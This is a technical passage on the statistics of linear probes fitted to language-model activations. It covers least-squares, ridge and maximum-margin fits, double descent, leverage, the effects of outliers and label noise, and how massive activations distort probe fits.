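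Every exact fit gives all positive texts the same score and all negative texts the same score. The within-class scatter along the weight vector is therefore zero, which makes Fisher's ratio infinite for every exact fit, so the ratio can't be used to choose among them. The minimum-norm solution is the exact fit with the shortest weight vector. With one positive and one negative text, that vector is $2\delta/\lVert\delta\rVert^2$, which is parallel to the difference in means $\delta$.

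### When least squares matches the maximum margin

Without an intercept, the maximum-margin probe is the shortest $w$ for which $y_i\,w^\top a_i\ge 1$ for every example, while the minimum-norm probe is the shortest $w$ for which these values all equal 1. The two probes are the same exactly when every example lies on the edge of the margin, which makes every example a "support vector".

Kaushik, McRae and colleagues (2023), in *New Equivalences Between Interpolation and SVMs*, restate an exact test for whether the minimum-norm least-squares and maximum-margin solutions coincide. The test leaves out one example, fits the minimum-norm probe to the others, and multiplies the left-out example's score by its label. The two solutions coincide if and only if this product is below 1 for every example. Suppose a true statement has the activation (1, 0) and a false one has (−3, −1). A probe fitted only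 to the true statement has weights (1, 0) and scores the false one at −3, so the product is 3 and the test fails. When both statements are used, the maximum-margin weights are still (1, 0). Least squares has to move the false statement's score from −3 to −1, which changes the weights to (1, −2) and turns the direction by 63 degrees. The "too correct" problem therefore affects the direction as well as the threshold.

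In very high dimensions the problem disappears, because activations become nearly perpendicular to one another and a probe fitted to the others gives the left-out example a score close to zero. Muthukumar, Narang and colleagues (2021), in *Classification vs regression in overparameterized regimes*, prove that for Gaussian activations with equal variance in every direction, the two solutions coincide with probability at least $1-2/n$ if

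$$d>10\,n\ln n+n-1$$

For 400 examples, that requires more than 24,365 dimensions. Ardeshir and colleagues found the exact threshold in the same model. As $n$ grows, the probability of a match jumps from 0 to 1 around $d=2n\ln n$, or about 4,793 dimensions for 400 examples. The jump came at nearly the same place in their simulations with six different distributions. A width of 4,096 is slightly below this threshold, but the transition is gradual at this sample size, so the theorem doesn't determine whether a match occurs.

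Real activations vary more in some directions than in others. The relevant quantity is then the total variance divided by the largest variance along any direction. Ardeshir and colleagues restate a theorem that guarantees a match, with high probability, when this ratio exceeds a constant times $n\ln n$. One dominant direction can make the ratio far smaller than the width. In layer 8 of Llama-2-7B, Emneby and colleagues measured a variance of 25,570 along the top principal direction, about 6,700 times the variance along one of their ridge probes.

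The condition is sufficient but not necessary. Kaushik and colleagues prove matches in some cases where the ratio is below $n$, and for activation coordinates that depend on one another. But they assume that the labels follow a particular probability model, whereas the earlier theorems allow arbitrary labels.

On separable data, an unpenalised logistic probe converges to the maximum-margin direction, so it matches an unpenalised least-squares probe whenever that probe also has the maximum-margin direction. With a few hundred texts and activations that have dominant directions, a researcher should check whether the two match instead of assuming it. The theorems also leave out the intercept and the penalties that most published probes use.

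### When an exact fit works on new texts

An exact fit can work well on new texts or fail completely. Muthukumar and colleagues analyse a model in which the activations are Gaussian and the label is the sign of one coordinate. Two numbers describe any probe in this model. The survival $SU$ is the fraction of the informative coordinate's correct weight that the probe retains. The contamination $CN$ is the standard deviation that all the other coordinates add to its scores. The squared error and the classification error on new texts are

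$$\text{squared error}=(1-SU)^2+CN^2,\qquad \text{classification error}=\frac12-\frac1\pi\arctan\frac{SU}{CN}$$

Suppose $SU=0.1$ and $CN=0.02$. The squared error is 0.81, compared with 1 for predicting zero on every text. Yet the probe classifies 94% of new texts correctly, because its accuracy depends only on the ratio $SU/CN$.

The outcome depends on how the variance is distributed across coordinates. If the informative coordinate belongs to a small group with much higher variance than the rest, both the squared error and the classification error go to zero as the dataset grows. If the difference in variance is smaller, the classification error still goes to zero, but the squared error approaches that of predicting zero. If all variances are nearly equal, classification becomes no better than guessing. For 400 texts and 4,096 coordinates of equal variance, the formula gives a classification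 error of about 42%, even though the probe fits the training set perfectly and the true rule is linear.

Adding coordinates can help or hurt. Liu and Xia (2026), in *Benign Overfitting under Heterogeneous Input Fusion*, study minimum-norm classifiers trained on two joined blocks of Gaussian inputs. They construct cases in which the combined classifier fails although each block works alone, as well as cases of the reverse. A researcher who joins the activations of two layers should therefore test the combined probe separately.

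Liang and Recht give a guarantee that needs neither Gaussian activations nor a match with the maximum margin. Take the examples in any order, and predict each one with the minimum-norm probe for the examples before it. If $w_i$ is the weight vector after $i$ examples and $s_i$ is the distance from activation $i$ to the span of the earlier ones, then

$$(y_i-w_{i-1}^\top a_i)^2=s_i^2\left(\lVert w_i\rVert^2-\lVert w_{i-1}\rVert^2\right)$$

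A badly predicted example makes the weight vector longer. Each $s_i$ is at most $R$, the length of the longest activation, and each mistake has a squared error of at least 1. Summing over all examples gives

$$\text{number of mistakes}\le R^2\,\lVert w_n\rVert^2$$

For random labels on 400 Gaussian activations of width 4,096 with unit variances, the bound is about 440, which is too large to be informative because there are only 400 examples. If the class averages instead lie 10 standard deviations apart, the bound falls to roughly 125, though the finished probe would misclassify almost no new texts. The bound is loose, but it shows why short weight vectors are a good sign.

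If the examples are independent draws from one distribution and the error never rises as examples are added, the finished probe's error rate is at most the expected bound divided by $n$. Raginsky and Recht (2026), in *Separating Geometry from Probability in the Analysis of Generalization*, do not assume independent draws. They bound the squared error on any new set of texts by the product of two factors. One measures how far the new activations extend in directions absent from the training set, and the other is the increase in $\lVert w\rVert^2$ needed to fit the new texts along with the training set. The second factor depends on the new labels, so the bound is more useful for explaining failures than for predicting them.

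### Why error can peak when examples and dimensions are nearly equal

An unpenalised probe can get worse with more data. Suppose the activations are Gaussian with equal variances, and the label is a linear score plus independent noise of variance $\sigma^2$. The noise in the training labels adds the following expected squared error on new texts:

$$\sigma^2\,\frac{d}{n-d-1}\ \text{ if } n>d+1,\qquad \sigma^2\,\frac{n}{d-n-1}\ \text{ if } d>n+1$$

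| Training texts, width 4,096 | Added error, in multiples of $\sigma^2$ |
|---|---|
| 400 | 0.11 |
| 2,000 | 0.95 |
| 4,000 | 42 |
| 4,200 | 40 |
| 8,000 | 1.05 |
| 40,000 | 0.11 |

The cause is the inverse of $X^\top X$, which divides by the training sample's variance along each direction. Even if every true variance is 1, the sample variances for 8,000 texts range from about 0.08 to 2.9. As $n$ falls towards $d$, the smallest sample variance approaches zero, so the probe puts a huge weight on a direction that hardly varied in training but does vary in new texts. With far fewer texts than dimensions, the minimum-norm solution gives no weight to directions in which the training texts don't vary, and the smallest nonzero sample variance is large again (about 4.8 for 400 texts). However, with so few texts the probe misses most of the true weight vector.

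This pattern is called double descent. Emneby and colleagues give a real example on the descending side of the peak. They fitted an unpenalised probe for people's birth years to 6,400 Llama-2-7B activations and measured a squared error of 0.05 on the training texts and 0.38 on held-out ones. Under the Gaussian model, the held-out error should be about $1/(1-d/n)^2 = 7.7$ times the training error, or 0.39.

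Cross-validation can run into the peak by accident. With 5,120 texts and five folds, each fit uses exactly 4,096 texts.

### The weight on each principal direction

The ridge penalty prevents the peak, and a change of coordinates shows how. The principal directions of the activations are perpendicular directions along which the centred training activations are uncorrelated. Let $z_{ik}$ be the coordinate of text $i$ along direction $k$, and $w_k$ the probe's weight there. With centred labels, the ridge loss is

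$$\sum_i\Big(\sum_k w_k z_{ik}-y_i\Big)^2+\lambda\sum_k w_k^2$$

Because the coordinates are uncorrelated, all products of two different weights cancel, and each direction becomes a separate problem. Setting the derivative with respect to $w_k$ to zero and dividing by $n$ gives the formula that Emneby and colleagues use:

$$w_k=\frac{\operatorname{cov}(z_k,y)}{\sigma_k^2+\lambda/n}$$

where $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance of the training activations along direction $k$. Compared with no penalty, ridge multiplies each weight by $\sigma_k^2/(\sigma_k^2+\lambda/n)$.

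In the toy case from the first section, the two principal directions have variances of 5.24 and 0.76. With four texts and $\lambda=4$, the penalty adds 1 to each. The weight vector's component along the first direction keeps 84% of its unpenalised value and the component along the second keeps 43%, so the weight vector changes from (0.5, −0.5) to (0.36, −0.18).

Now take a direction $v$ that is unrelated to the label. In a finite sample, its covariance with the label still differs from zero by chance, typically by $\sigma_v\sigma_y/\sqrt n$, where $\sigma_y$ is the standard deviation of the labels (1 for balanced labels of ±1). Without a penalty, its weight therefore has a typical size of

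$$|w_v|\approx\frac{\sigma_v\sigma_y/\sqrt n}{\sigma_v^2}=\frac{\sigma_y}{\sigma_v\sqrt n}$$

The typical noise weight on a direction grows as the variance along that direction shrinks. With 8,000 texts and balanced labels, it is about 0.011 for a direction with a standard deviation of 1, and about 1.1 for one with a standard deviation of 0.01. A ridge penalty of $\lambda=80$ leaves the first weight almost unchanged and reduces the second to 0.011. For any $\lambda>0$, the typical noise weight is at most $\sigma_y/(2\sqrt\lambda)$, regardless of the variance.

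Most directions in activation space can have no detectable relation to the label. In the birth-year data, 3,976 of the 4,096 principal directions had a covariance with the label within three standard errors of zero. An unpenalised probe gives all of these directions some weight.

However, a direction with low variance may carry real information about the label, as the second direction in the toy case does. Ridge still shrinks its weight by the same factor as the weight of a useless direction with equal variance.

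### From the Fisher direction to the difference in means

The previous section split $X^\top X$ into the within-class scatter $S$ and a term for the difference in means $\delta$. Adding $\lambda I$ to $S$ and repeating the algebra shows that, for every $\lambda$ above zero, the ridge weights are a positive multiple of

$$(S+\lambda I)^{-1}\delta$$

As $\lambda$ approaches zero, the ridge direction approaches the Fisher direction $S^{-1}\delta$ if $S$ is invertible. If it isn't, the weights approach the minimum-norm solution. As $\lambda$ grows large, $\lambda I$ dominates $S$ and the direction approaches $\delta$, the difference in means. In the toy case, the ridge direction is $(4+\lambda,\,-4)$. Rescaled so that the first component is 1, it moves from (1, −1) with no penalty to (1, −0.5) at $\lambda=4$ and (1, −0.1) at $\lambda=36$, and approaches (1, 0) as $\lambda$ increases further.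 A larger penalty makes the probe depend less on the covariance estimated from the training data.

Too strong a penalty brings back noise, this time from high-variance directions. As the penalty grows, the probe approaches the difference in means, where each weight is proportional to the direction's covariance with the label. Chance covariance grows with a direction's standard deviation. For example, the largest variance of any direction in the birth-year data is 25,570. If a direction with that variance is unrelated to a balanced label, its chance covariance over 8,000 texts is about 1.8. A direction with a standard deviation of 2 and a correlation of 0.9 with the label has the same covariance, so the two get equal weight. The unrelated direction then dominates the scores because it has 80 times the standard deviation. A moderate penalty avoids this, because the formula still divides the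 unrelated direction's covariance by its variance of 25,570.

*Asymptotic Properties of Support Vector Machines in High-Dimension, Low-Sample-Size Settings* (Nakayama, 2026) proves a related result for maximum-margin classifiers. If a few directions hold a fixed share of the total variance, the error does not go to zero as the number of dimensions grows, even if a dominant direction is perpendicular to the difference in means. The result assumes a fixed number of examples and a gap between the classes that grows no faster than the noise. The explicit calculation uses one example per class. In that case, the minimum-norm least-squares probe has the same direction as the maximum-margin classifier, so the result also applies to least squares. Nakayama also proposes removing the uninformative dominant directions before fitting, but proves that this drives the error to zero only if the number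 of examples also grows.

### Covariance shrinkage

Statisticians who work with the Fisher direction often repair the covariance estimate itself. Let $\hat\Sigma=S/n$ be the within-class covariance, and let $\nu$ be the average variance per dimension. Covariance shrinkage replaces $\hat\Sigma$ with a blend:

$$\hat\Sigma_\alpha=(1-\alpha)\hat\Sigma+\alpha\,\nu I,\qquad 0<\alpha<1$$

The blend raises the variances that are too small and lowers those that are too large, which counteracts the spread that sampling creates. It is also invertible when there are fewer texts than dimensions. Multiplying its inverse by $\delta$ gives exactly the ridge direction for

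$$\lambda=n\,\nu\,\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}$$

Shrinkage towards a multiple of the identity and the ridge penalty therefore produce the same set of directions. They differ in how researchers choose the strength. Unlike a value of $\lambda$, a value of $\alpha=0.1$ has a similar meaning for any dataset. In 2004, Olivier Ledoit and Michael Wolf published a formula that estimates a good $\alpha$ without cross-validation. The formula is designed to make the covariance matrix accurate, which may not give the highest AUROC.

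### What a held-out score can and cannot establish

Choosing $\lambda$ by its score on held-out texts protects against weights that only fit noise, because chance covariances do not recur in new samples. For the birth-year probes, the unpenalised probe's error rose from 0.05 on the training texts to 0.38 on the held-out texts, while the ridge probe's error rose only from 0.27 to 0.28. Emneby and colleagues chose the ridge probe's $\lambda$ by the effect of interventions, so choosing it by held-out score might have given an even lower held-out error.

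How well choosing the penalty on held-out texts protects against overfitting depends on how the texts are split. If near-copies of a statement appear in both the training and held-out sets, the probe can score well by recognising them, and the search will select too small a penalty. Keeping all versions of a statement in the same set prevents this. The selected penalty's held-out score is also slightly too optimistic because it is the best of several, so the final estimate needs a third set of texts that wasn't used to choose the penalty.

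Cross-validation finds the best penalty only for texts like the held-out ones. If true statements are longer than false ones throughout the dataset, the label covaries with length in every split, so cross-validation does not select against probes that rely on length. A larger $\lambda$ may work better on new kinds of text, for the same reason that the difference in means can.

A good held-out score also does not show that the model uses the probe's direction. In a small transformer that Emneby and colleagues also studied, the unpenalised probe had less than a tenth of the ridge probe's held-out error, but changing activations along its direction had almost no effect on the model's output.

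## Theory: how outliers and wrong labels change the fit

Least squares sums squared errors over all training examples, so a few examples with large errors can outweigh many with small ones. Outliers and wrong labels can both cause such errors. An outlier here is a training example whose activation lies far from the rest, whether or not its label is right. Statistics courses often use the word differently. In Penn State's *Influential Points*, for example, an outlier is an observation whose response is far from its predicted value, and an observation with unusual predictor values has "high leverage".

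### Leverage and the effect of deleting one example

Let $x_i=a_i-\bar a$ be the centred activation of text $i$. Its leverage is

$$h_i=\frac1n+x_i^\top(X^\top X)^{-1}x_i$$

If a researcher raises the label of text $i$ by 1 and refits the probe, the score of that text rises by its leverage $h_i$. Leverage lies between 0 and 1 and depends only on the activations. A text with leverage 1 gets a score equal to its label, whatever the label is.

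The leverages of an unpenalised probe add up to $d+1$. With 8,000 texts and a width of 4,096, the average is 0.51, so a typical text determines about half of its own score. No text here can reach twice the average, the level that course notes from Carnegie Mellon University treat as worryingly large, because a leverage cannot exceed 1. A ridge penalty lowers every leverage because it adds $\lambda I$ to $X^\top X$ before the inversion.

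Let $r_i$ be the residual, the label minus the score. Deleting text $i$ and refitting changes the weights from $w$ to $w_{(-i)}$, where

$$w-w_{(-i)}=\frac{(X^\top X)^{-1}x_i\,r_i}{1-h_i}$$

The textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) derives this from the Sherman–Morrison formula, which updates an inverse matrix when one example drops out. A researcher can fit the probe once and compute every leave-one-out version from that fit.

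In the earlier one-dimensional case, with negatives at 0 and 1 and positives at 2 and 21, the example at 21 has a residual of only −0.09 but a leverage of 0.995. Dividing the residual by $1-h_i$ gives −18.7, which is the error on this example of a probe fitted to the other three. Deleting the example raises the weight from 0.073 to 1. The residual is small because the example pulls the line close to its own label, so a researcher who looked only at residuals would miss its influence. *Fast and Robust Least Squares Estimation in Corrupted Linear Models* (2014) combines residual and leverage into one measure of influence, $r_i^2h_i/(1-h_i)^2$, which is the total squared change in the training scores when the example is removed.

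Several examples can also distort a fit together. Konrad and Kuschnig (2025), in *Testing Most Influential Sets*, give the exact formula for deleting a set $G$ of examples, with an optional ridge penalty. Moving the terms for $G$ to the right-hand side of the normal equations gives

$$(X_{-G}^\top X_{-G}+\lambda I)\,w=X_{-G}^\top y_{-G}+X_G^\top r_G$$

where $-G$ marks the remaining examples. The probe fitted without $G$ satisfies the same equation without the last term. Subtracting one from the other gives

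$$w-w_{(-G)}=(X_{-G}^\top X_{-G}+\lambda I)^{-1}X_G^\top r_G$$

Konrad and Kuschnig cite a case in which removing two countries from the data eliminates an estimated effect of geography on economic development. They also warn that the influence function, the usual first-order approximation, systematically underestimates the effect of sets of examples and of highly influential examples.

### The pull of one example under squared and logistic loss

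A similar formula holds for other convex losses. Cui (2026), in *Influence Diagnostics in High-dimensional M-estimation*, uses an approximation for ridge-penalised probes with a smooth loss $\ell$ and no intercept:

$$w-w_{(-i)}\approx-\frac1n\,\ell'(s_i)\,H^{-1}a_i$$

Here $s_i$ is the score of example $i$, and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the average penalised loss over the other examples. An example's effect on the weights is therefore the derivative of its loss times its activation, adjusted for how tightly the other examples constrain the weights in each direction.

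The derivative of half the squared error with respect to the score is $s_i-y_i$, which grows without bound as the score moves away from the label. The derivative of the logistic loss has size $1/(1+e^{y_is_i})$, which never exceeds 1. For a positive example with a score of −10, the derivative has size 11 under squared loss and just under 1 under logistic loss. With a "too correct" score of +10, the size is 9 under squared loss and 0.00005 under logistic loss.

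Under both losses, an example's gradient is the derivative of the loss with respect to the probe's output, multiplied by the activation. If a mislabelled example lies far on the wrong side, doubling its activation roughly quadruples its gradient under squared loss, because the residual also doubles. Under logistic loss the gradient only about doubles, but it still has no upper limit because the activation can be arbitrarily long.

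Cui finds that under logistic loss, the most influential examples tend to lie near the decision boundary, and checks this on handwritten digits and chest X-rays. The theory assumes Gaussian inputs, and the main result also assumes correct labels. Mislabeled examples far from the boundary differ because the derivative of the logistic loss is close to its maximum magnitude for them.

### Correctly labelled outliers

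A two-dimensional data set allows an exact comparison of the fitting rules. The positives are (1, 1) and (1, −1), and the negatives are (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). Least squares, maximum margin and difference in means all give the direction (1, 0).

Now add a correctly labelled pair of outliers, a positive at (5, 10) and a negative at (−5, −10). For least squares,

$$X^\top X=\begin{pmatrix}54&100\\100&204\end{pmatrix},\qquad X^\top y=\begin{pmatrix}14\\20\end{pmatrix},\qquad w\approx\begin{pmatrix}0.84\\-0.31\end{pmatrix}$$

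The direction tilts 20.5 degrees away from the positive outlier. That outlier would score 5 under the old weights, and the tilt lowers its score to 1.06, close to its target of 1. The two original positives still score higher than the two original negatives, so the AUROC on those four points is 1.

The maximum-margin and unpenalised logistic directions do not tilt, because the new pair lies well outside the margin. The difference in means is proportional to (7, 10), a tilt of 55 degrees towards the outlier. This direction scores the positive at (1, −1) below the negative at (−1, 1), which lowers the AUROC on the four original points to 0.75.

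Least squares can also do worse than the difference in means. Suppose the outliers lie at (20, 10) and (−20, −10), again with correct labels. The least-squares direction then tilts by 57 degrees and ranks the four original points with an AUROC of 0.75. The difference in means tilts by 24 degrees and ranks them perfectly. Here the outliers lie closer to the axis that separates the classes, so bringing their scores down to the labels removes much of the weight required to fit the other points.

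As an outlier moves further out in a fixed direction, the least-squares weight along that direction approaches zero, because any larger weight would give the outlier a huge score. The damage therefore depends on how much the outlier's direction overlaps with the useful direction. For outliers along the line through (5, 10), the probe tilts by at most 26.6 degrees.

### Mislabelled outliers

Replace the added pair with a mislabelled one, a negative at (5, 0) and a positive at (−5, 0). Least squares now gives

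$$w=\left(\frac{4-10}{4+50},\,0\right)=\left(-\tfrac19,\,0\right)$$

The direction has reversed, and the AUROC on the four original points is 0. The difference in means becomes (−2, 0) and logistic regression gives about (−0.25, 0), so both also reverse, even though the logistic loss has a bounded derivative.

All three rules reverse when the mislabelled pair lies more than 2 units from the centre. At zero weights, the squared and logistic losses both pull the probe in the direction of $\sum_i y_ia_i$, which is also the direction of the difference in means here. The four original points contribute 4 to the first coordinate of this sum, and the mislabelled pair subtracts twice its distance from the centre, so the coordinate is negative when that distance exceeds 2.

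At the least-squares solution, the two mislabelled points have residuals of size 0.44 and the four correct ones have residuals of size 1.11, so residuals do not reveal the wrong labels in this case. Statisticians call this masking. Deleting one of the mislabelled points changes the first weight from −0.11 to 0, but deleting both changes it to 1. *Real-time discriminant analysis in the presence of label and measurement noise* (2020) illustrates masking with a quadratic classifier fitted to 180 examples. Replacing 13 of them with outlying points moved the boundary so far that a cluster of outliers fell on the side matching its labels.

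### Uniform label noise shrinks the weights

Wrong labels do less harm if they are spread evenly over the examples. *Noise Tolerance Under Risk Minimization* (Manwani and Sastry, 2011) proves this for uniform label noise, where every label is wrong with the same probability $\eta<0.5$.

Write $\tilde a$ for an activation with an extra coordinate equal to 1, and $\tilde w$ for the weights together with the intercept. For the whole population, least squares gives

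$$\tilde w=E[\tilde a\tilde a^\top]^{-1}E[\tilde a\,y]$$

Let $\hat y$ be the recorded label. It equals $y$ with probability $1-\eta$ and $-y$ with probability $\eta$, so its average for a given activation and true label is

$$(1-\eta)\,y-\eta\,y=(1-2\eta)\,y$$

The inverse matrix contains no labels, so noise affects only the second factor:

$$\tilde w_\eta=E[\tilde a\tilde a^\top]^{-1}E[\tilde a\,\hat y]=(1-2\eta)\,\tilde w$$

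With 20% wrong labels, every score shrinks to 60% of its clean value. The direction, the ranking of texts, the AUROC and the decisions at a threshold of zero stay the same. A researcher who uses a different threshold has to multiply it by 0.6 to keep the same decisions.

The theorem depends on the shape of squared loss. Manwani and Sastry show with a small example that it fails for logistic loss. Two negatives lie at 5 and 10, a positive lies at 11, and the classifier is $x+b$, with only $b$ to fit. Under 30% uniform noise, the best $b$ moves from −10.51 to −9.86, which misclassifies the point at 10. Because the slope is fixed at 1, the noise can change only the threshold, not the ranking. Under the conditions of Li and Duan's theorem, a logistic probe also keeps its direction, since the noisy label still depends on the activation only through one projection.

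### Class-dependent noise moves the threshold

Labellers may miss deceptive answers more often than they falsely accuse honest ones. Let $\rho_+$ be the share of positives with a negative recorded label, and $\rho_-$ the share of negatives with a positive one. The average recorded label is $1-2\rho_+$ for true positives and $-(1-2\rho_-)$ for true negatives. One line passes through both values:

$$E[\hat y\mid y]=(1-\rho_+-\rho_-)\,y+(\rho_--\rho_+)$$

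If the errors depend only on the true class, the constant at the end has no covariance with the activation. It therefore affects only the intercept. If $s$ is the score of the clean probe, the noisy probe's score is

$$s_{\text{noisy}}=(1-\rho_+-\rho_-)\,s+(\rho_--\rho_+)$$

The ranking stays the same as long as the two mislabelling rates add up to less than 1, but the decision boundary at a score of zero generally moves. For example, suppose the classes are balanced Gaussians at a Mahalanobis distance of 2, and the labellers miss 40% of the positives but make no other errors. A score of zero from a probe trained on these labels then corresponds to a score of 0.67 from a probe trained on correct labels. Recall at the zero threshold falls from 84% to 37% and the false positive rate falls from 16% to 1%, while the AUROC stays at 0.92.

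This differs from the claim in Manwani and Sastry's abstract that squared loss tolerates only uniform noise, because they define tolerance differently. By their definition, a rule tolerates noise if the sign of its score classifies clean data as accurately as it would have without the noise, so a shifted intercept counts as a failure. They remark that least squares may fail under class-dependent noise but that Fisher's discriminant does not. Both rules have the same direction, but Manwani and Sastry fit Fisher's discriminant with label codes that average zero over the training set, which puts the threshold at the average activation regardless of the recorded labels.

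*Classification with imperfect training labels* (2018) gives a matching result for linear discriminant analysis under uniform label noise. If the classes are Gaussian and share a covariance matrix, the fitted boundary becomes parallel to the best possible one as the training set grows, at any noise rate below one half. Wrong labels move the means of the two labelled classes towards each other along the line between the true means, so the difference in means keeps its direction. They also add spread within each labelled class, but only along that same direction, so the Fisher direction does not change.

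Wrong test labels lower the measured performance of even a perfect probe. In an example with linear discriminant analysis, *Asymmetric error control under imperfect supervision* (2021) shows that label corruption shrinks the gap between the two classes' score distributions by a constant factor. The AUROC's excess over 0.5 shrinks by the same factor. With balanced classes and 20% uniform noise in the test labels, a probe with a true AUROC of 0.92 has a measured AUROC of 0.75.

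### Example-dependent noise can change the direction

If the error rate depends on the activation, the factor $1-2\eta(a)$ stays inside the average:

$$\tilde w_\eta=E[\tilde a\tilde a^\top]^{-1}E\big[(1-2\eta(a))\,\tilde a\,y\big]$$

Examples with unreliable labels now contribute less than the others, which can tilt the probe. Manwani and Sastry show this with 36 points around a circle, at 5, 15, 25 degrees and so on. The 18 points in the upper half are positive, and the rest are negative. Without noise, a probe with no intercept has weights (0, 1.27) and separates the classes perfectly.

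They then set the label error rate to 40% for the six points between 15 and 65 degrees and the six opposite them, and leave the other labels clean. The weights become (−0.39, 0.95), a tilt of 22 degrees, and the probe misclassifies four of the 36 points. (The paper prints weights of (−0.342, 0.988), which correspond to an error rate of 35%, but the four errors are the same.) No change of threshold can remove all the errors, because the AUROC falls from 1 to 0.97.

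In deception data, labellers may miss lies mainly in certain kinds of answer, such as long or technical ones. The probe would then partly learn which answers the labellers understood. Errors that cluster in borderline cases are less harmful. If the error rate depends only on the projection $t$ that determines the true label, Brillinger's conditions can still hold, in which case least squares recovers the right direction.

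### Wrong labels increase the number of examples needed

The theorem for uniform noise describes the limit of unlimited data. In a finite sample, each weight also has a chance component of about $\sigma_y/(\sigma_v\sqrt n)$. Flipping balanced labels leaves their standard deviation $\sigma_y$ at 1, so the chance component stays the same size while the true weights shrink by $1-2\eta$. To restore the original ratio, a researcher needs about

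$$\frac{1}{(1-2\eta)^2}$$

times as many examples. The factor is 1.6 at 10% noise, 2.8 at 20%, 6.3 at 30% and 25 at 40%.

This holds when the signal is weak, meaning that the activations explain little of the label variance even with clean labels. If they explain a share $R^2$, clean labels leave a residual variance of $1-R^2$, and noisy labels leave $1-(1-2\eta)^2R^2$. Treating the residual variance as equal for all texts, the cost is approximately

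$$\frac{1-(1-2\eta)^2R^2}{(1-2\eta)^2\,(1-R^2)}$$

For $R^2=0.5$ and 20% noise, this is 4.6. The cost rises because clean labels would have determined the weights more precisely.

These estimates rely on errors averaging out over many texts, and a large sample alone does not guarantee that. *Linear Model and Extensions* reports a theorem that, for independent, non-Gaussian errors, every weighted sum of the least-squares coefficients becomes Gaussian if and only if the largest leverage goes to zero. One extreme text can keep the largest leverage near 1 in a sample of any size.

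### When the probe fits every wrong label exactly

With 400 texts and a width of 4,096, an unpenalised probe usually matches every label, including the wrong ones. Every leverage is then 1 and every residual is 0. The weights are still a linear function of the labels, so their average over random draws of the errors is exactly $1-2\eta$ times the clean weights. A researcher has only one draw, and the weights it produces can differ from that average.

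If the centred activations are perpendicular to one another and equally long, the minimum-norm weights are proportional to $\sum_i y_ix_i$. The cosine of the angle between the clean and noisy weight vectors then equals the share of correct labels minus the share of wrong ones. With 20% of the labels wrong, the cosine is 0.6 and the angle is 53 degrees, whereas under the population theorem the angle would be zero. In the earlier Gaussian model with 400 texts and 4,096 coordinates of equal variance, this noise raises the classification error on new texts from about 42% to 45%, a small increase only because the clean probe was already poor.

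Near-duplicates with conflicting labels can do much more damage. Liang and Recht show how a minimum-norm exact fit changes when one more example arrives:

$$w_i=w_{i-1}+\frac{y_i-w_{i-1}^\top a_i}{s_i^2}\,a_i^{\perp}$$

Here $a_i^{\perp}$ is the part of the new activation perpendicular to all earlier ones, and $s_i$ is its length. Suppose two versions of a statement have activations 0.1 apart, and a labeller marks one as true and the other as false. An exact fit must give them scores 2 apart, so the weight vector must have length at least 20. A ridge penalty avoids this because it allows the probe to miss one or both labels.

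### Where outlying activations come from in language models

Transformer language models regularly produce extreme values called massive activations, even on ordinary text. For a few tokens, a few coordinates are often several orders of magnitude larger than the rest. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces them through Llama and Qwen models. They appear abruptly in one or two early blocks, stay in the residual stream through the middle layers, and disappear near the end, when late blocks add values of opposite sign. In Llama-2-7B, they last from the second of its 32 layers to the second-to-last. Probes usually read from the layers in between.

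The first token of a text triggers massive activations most reliably. Sun and colleagues placed the vocabulary items of seven models in the first position, and more than 98% of the items in every model produced massive activations there. The first token can attend only to itself, so the attention block applies the same linear map to it in every text. This map moves its activation towards a direction that the next feed-forward block strongly amplifies. Full stops, line breaks and other delimiters can produce massive activations in a similar way, because in some attention heads they attend mostly to themselves.

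Researchers disagree about the details of the amplification. Sun and colleagues assume that the activation function in the relevant block leaves its inputs almost unchanged. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, tested six models and found that this assumption approximately holds in only one. They attribute the effect to a single coordinate of the block's input. In LLaMA-3.2-1B, this coordinate averaged about 8.8 for the affected tokens, and the resulting massive activations reached about 400. When they fed random vectors to the block, the output was massive if the largest value was in that coordinate, but not if it was in another. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) also reports that massive activations emerge within a single layer, and that their direction then remains stable.

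Massive activations distort a probe mainly when some training texts have them and others don't. If every text has the same extreme value, centring removes it. But if the researcher reads activations from the last token and a few texts end in a delimiter that triggers a massive activation, those texts become outliers. A text that is the only one with the extreme value has leverage close to 1. If ten texts share the value, each has leverage of at least about 0.1, and the probe can use the coordinate where it occurs as a marker for that group.

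Averaging over tokens can also make a coordinate depend on the length of the text. Suppose the first token has a value of 400 in one coordinate, and the other tokens have values near zero there. The average is then about 20 for a text of 20 tokens and about 2 for a text of 200. If deceptive and honest answers differ in length, the probe may separate them by length rather than by deception. Leaving the first token out of the average avoids this problem and loses almost no information.

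Not every model has activations this extreme. Sun and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch and found that an extra normalisation step at the output of each block cut the largest value from 3,818 to 520, while language modelling improved slightly. Researchers therefore have to check the size of individual coordinates in each new model.

### Remedies and their costs

The remedies behave differently from one another on the two six-point data sets. Tilts in the table are relative to the correct direction (1, 0), and "away" and "towards" refer to the positive outlier at (5, 10).

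| Change to the least-squares fit | Correctly labelled pair at (5, 10) and (−5, −10) | Mislabelled pair at (5, 0) and (−5, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.5° away | Reversed |
| Standardising each coordinate | 20.5° away | Reversed |
| Scaling every activation to length 1 | 6.3° towards | Correct |
| Huber loss with a threshold of 1 | 20.5° away | Reversed |
| Removing the two longest activations | No tilt | Correct |
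| Ridge penalty with $\lambda=16$ | No tilt | Reversed |
| Relabelling the examples it misclassifies | 20.5° away | Reversed |

Standardising divides each coordinate by its standard deviation. Without a penalty, this has no effect on least-squares scores, because the weights adjust to compensate. With a ridge penalty, it stops large-scale coordinates from dominating the fit, but it also amplifies coordinates that are mostly noise. Standardising works badly when there are massive activations. If 1% of texts have a value of 400 in a coordinate whose standard deviation is otherwise 1, the overall standard deviation is about 40. Standardising then leaves those texts about ten standard deviations from the mean and shrinks the ordinary variation in that coordinate to a fortieth of its size. Dividing by a robust measure of spread instead, such as the interquartile range, preserves the ordinary variation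 but leaves the outliers just as extreme relative to it.

Length normalisation divides each activation by its length, so that no example influences the fit more just because its activation is long. This discards any evidence that length carries, and the researcher must also normalise the activations of new texts. Massive activations make the method less useful. Sun and colleagues found that normalising the affected tokens turns them into nearly identical vectors, because a few huge coordinates determine almost the entire length. If one coordinate is 400 and the other 2,047 have a typical size of 1, normalisation shrinks the rest about nine times as much as it would without the large one. Removing the extreme coordinates first avoids this, but also removes any information they carry.

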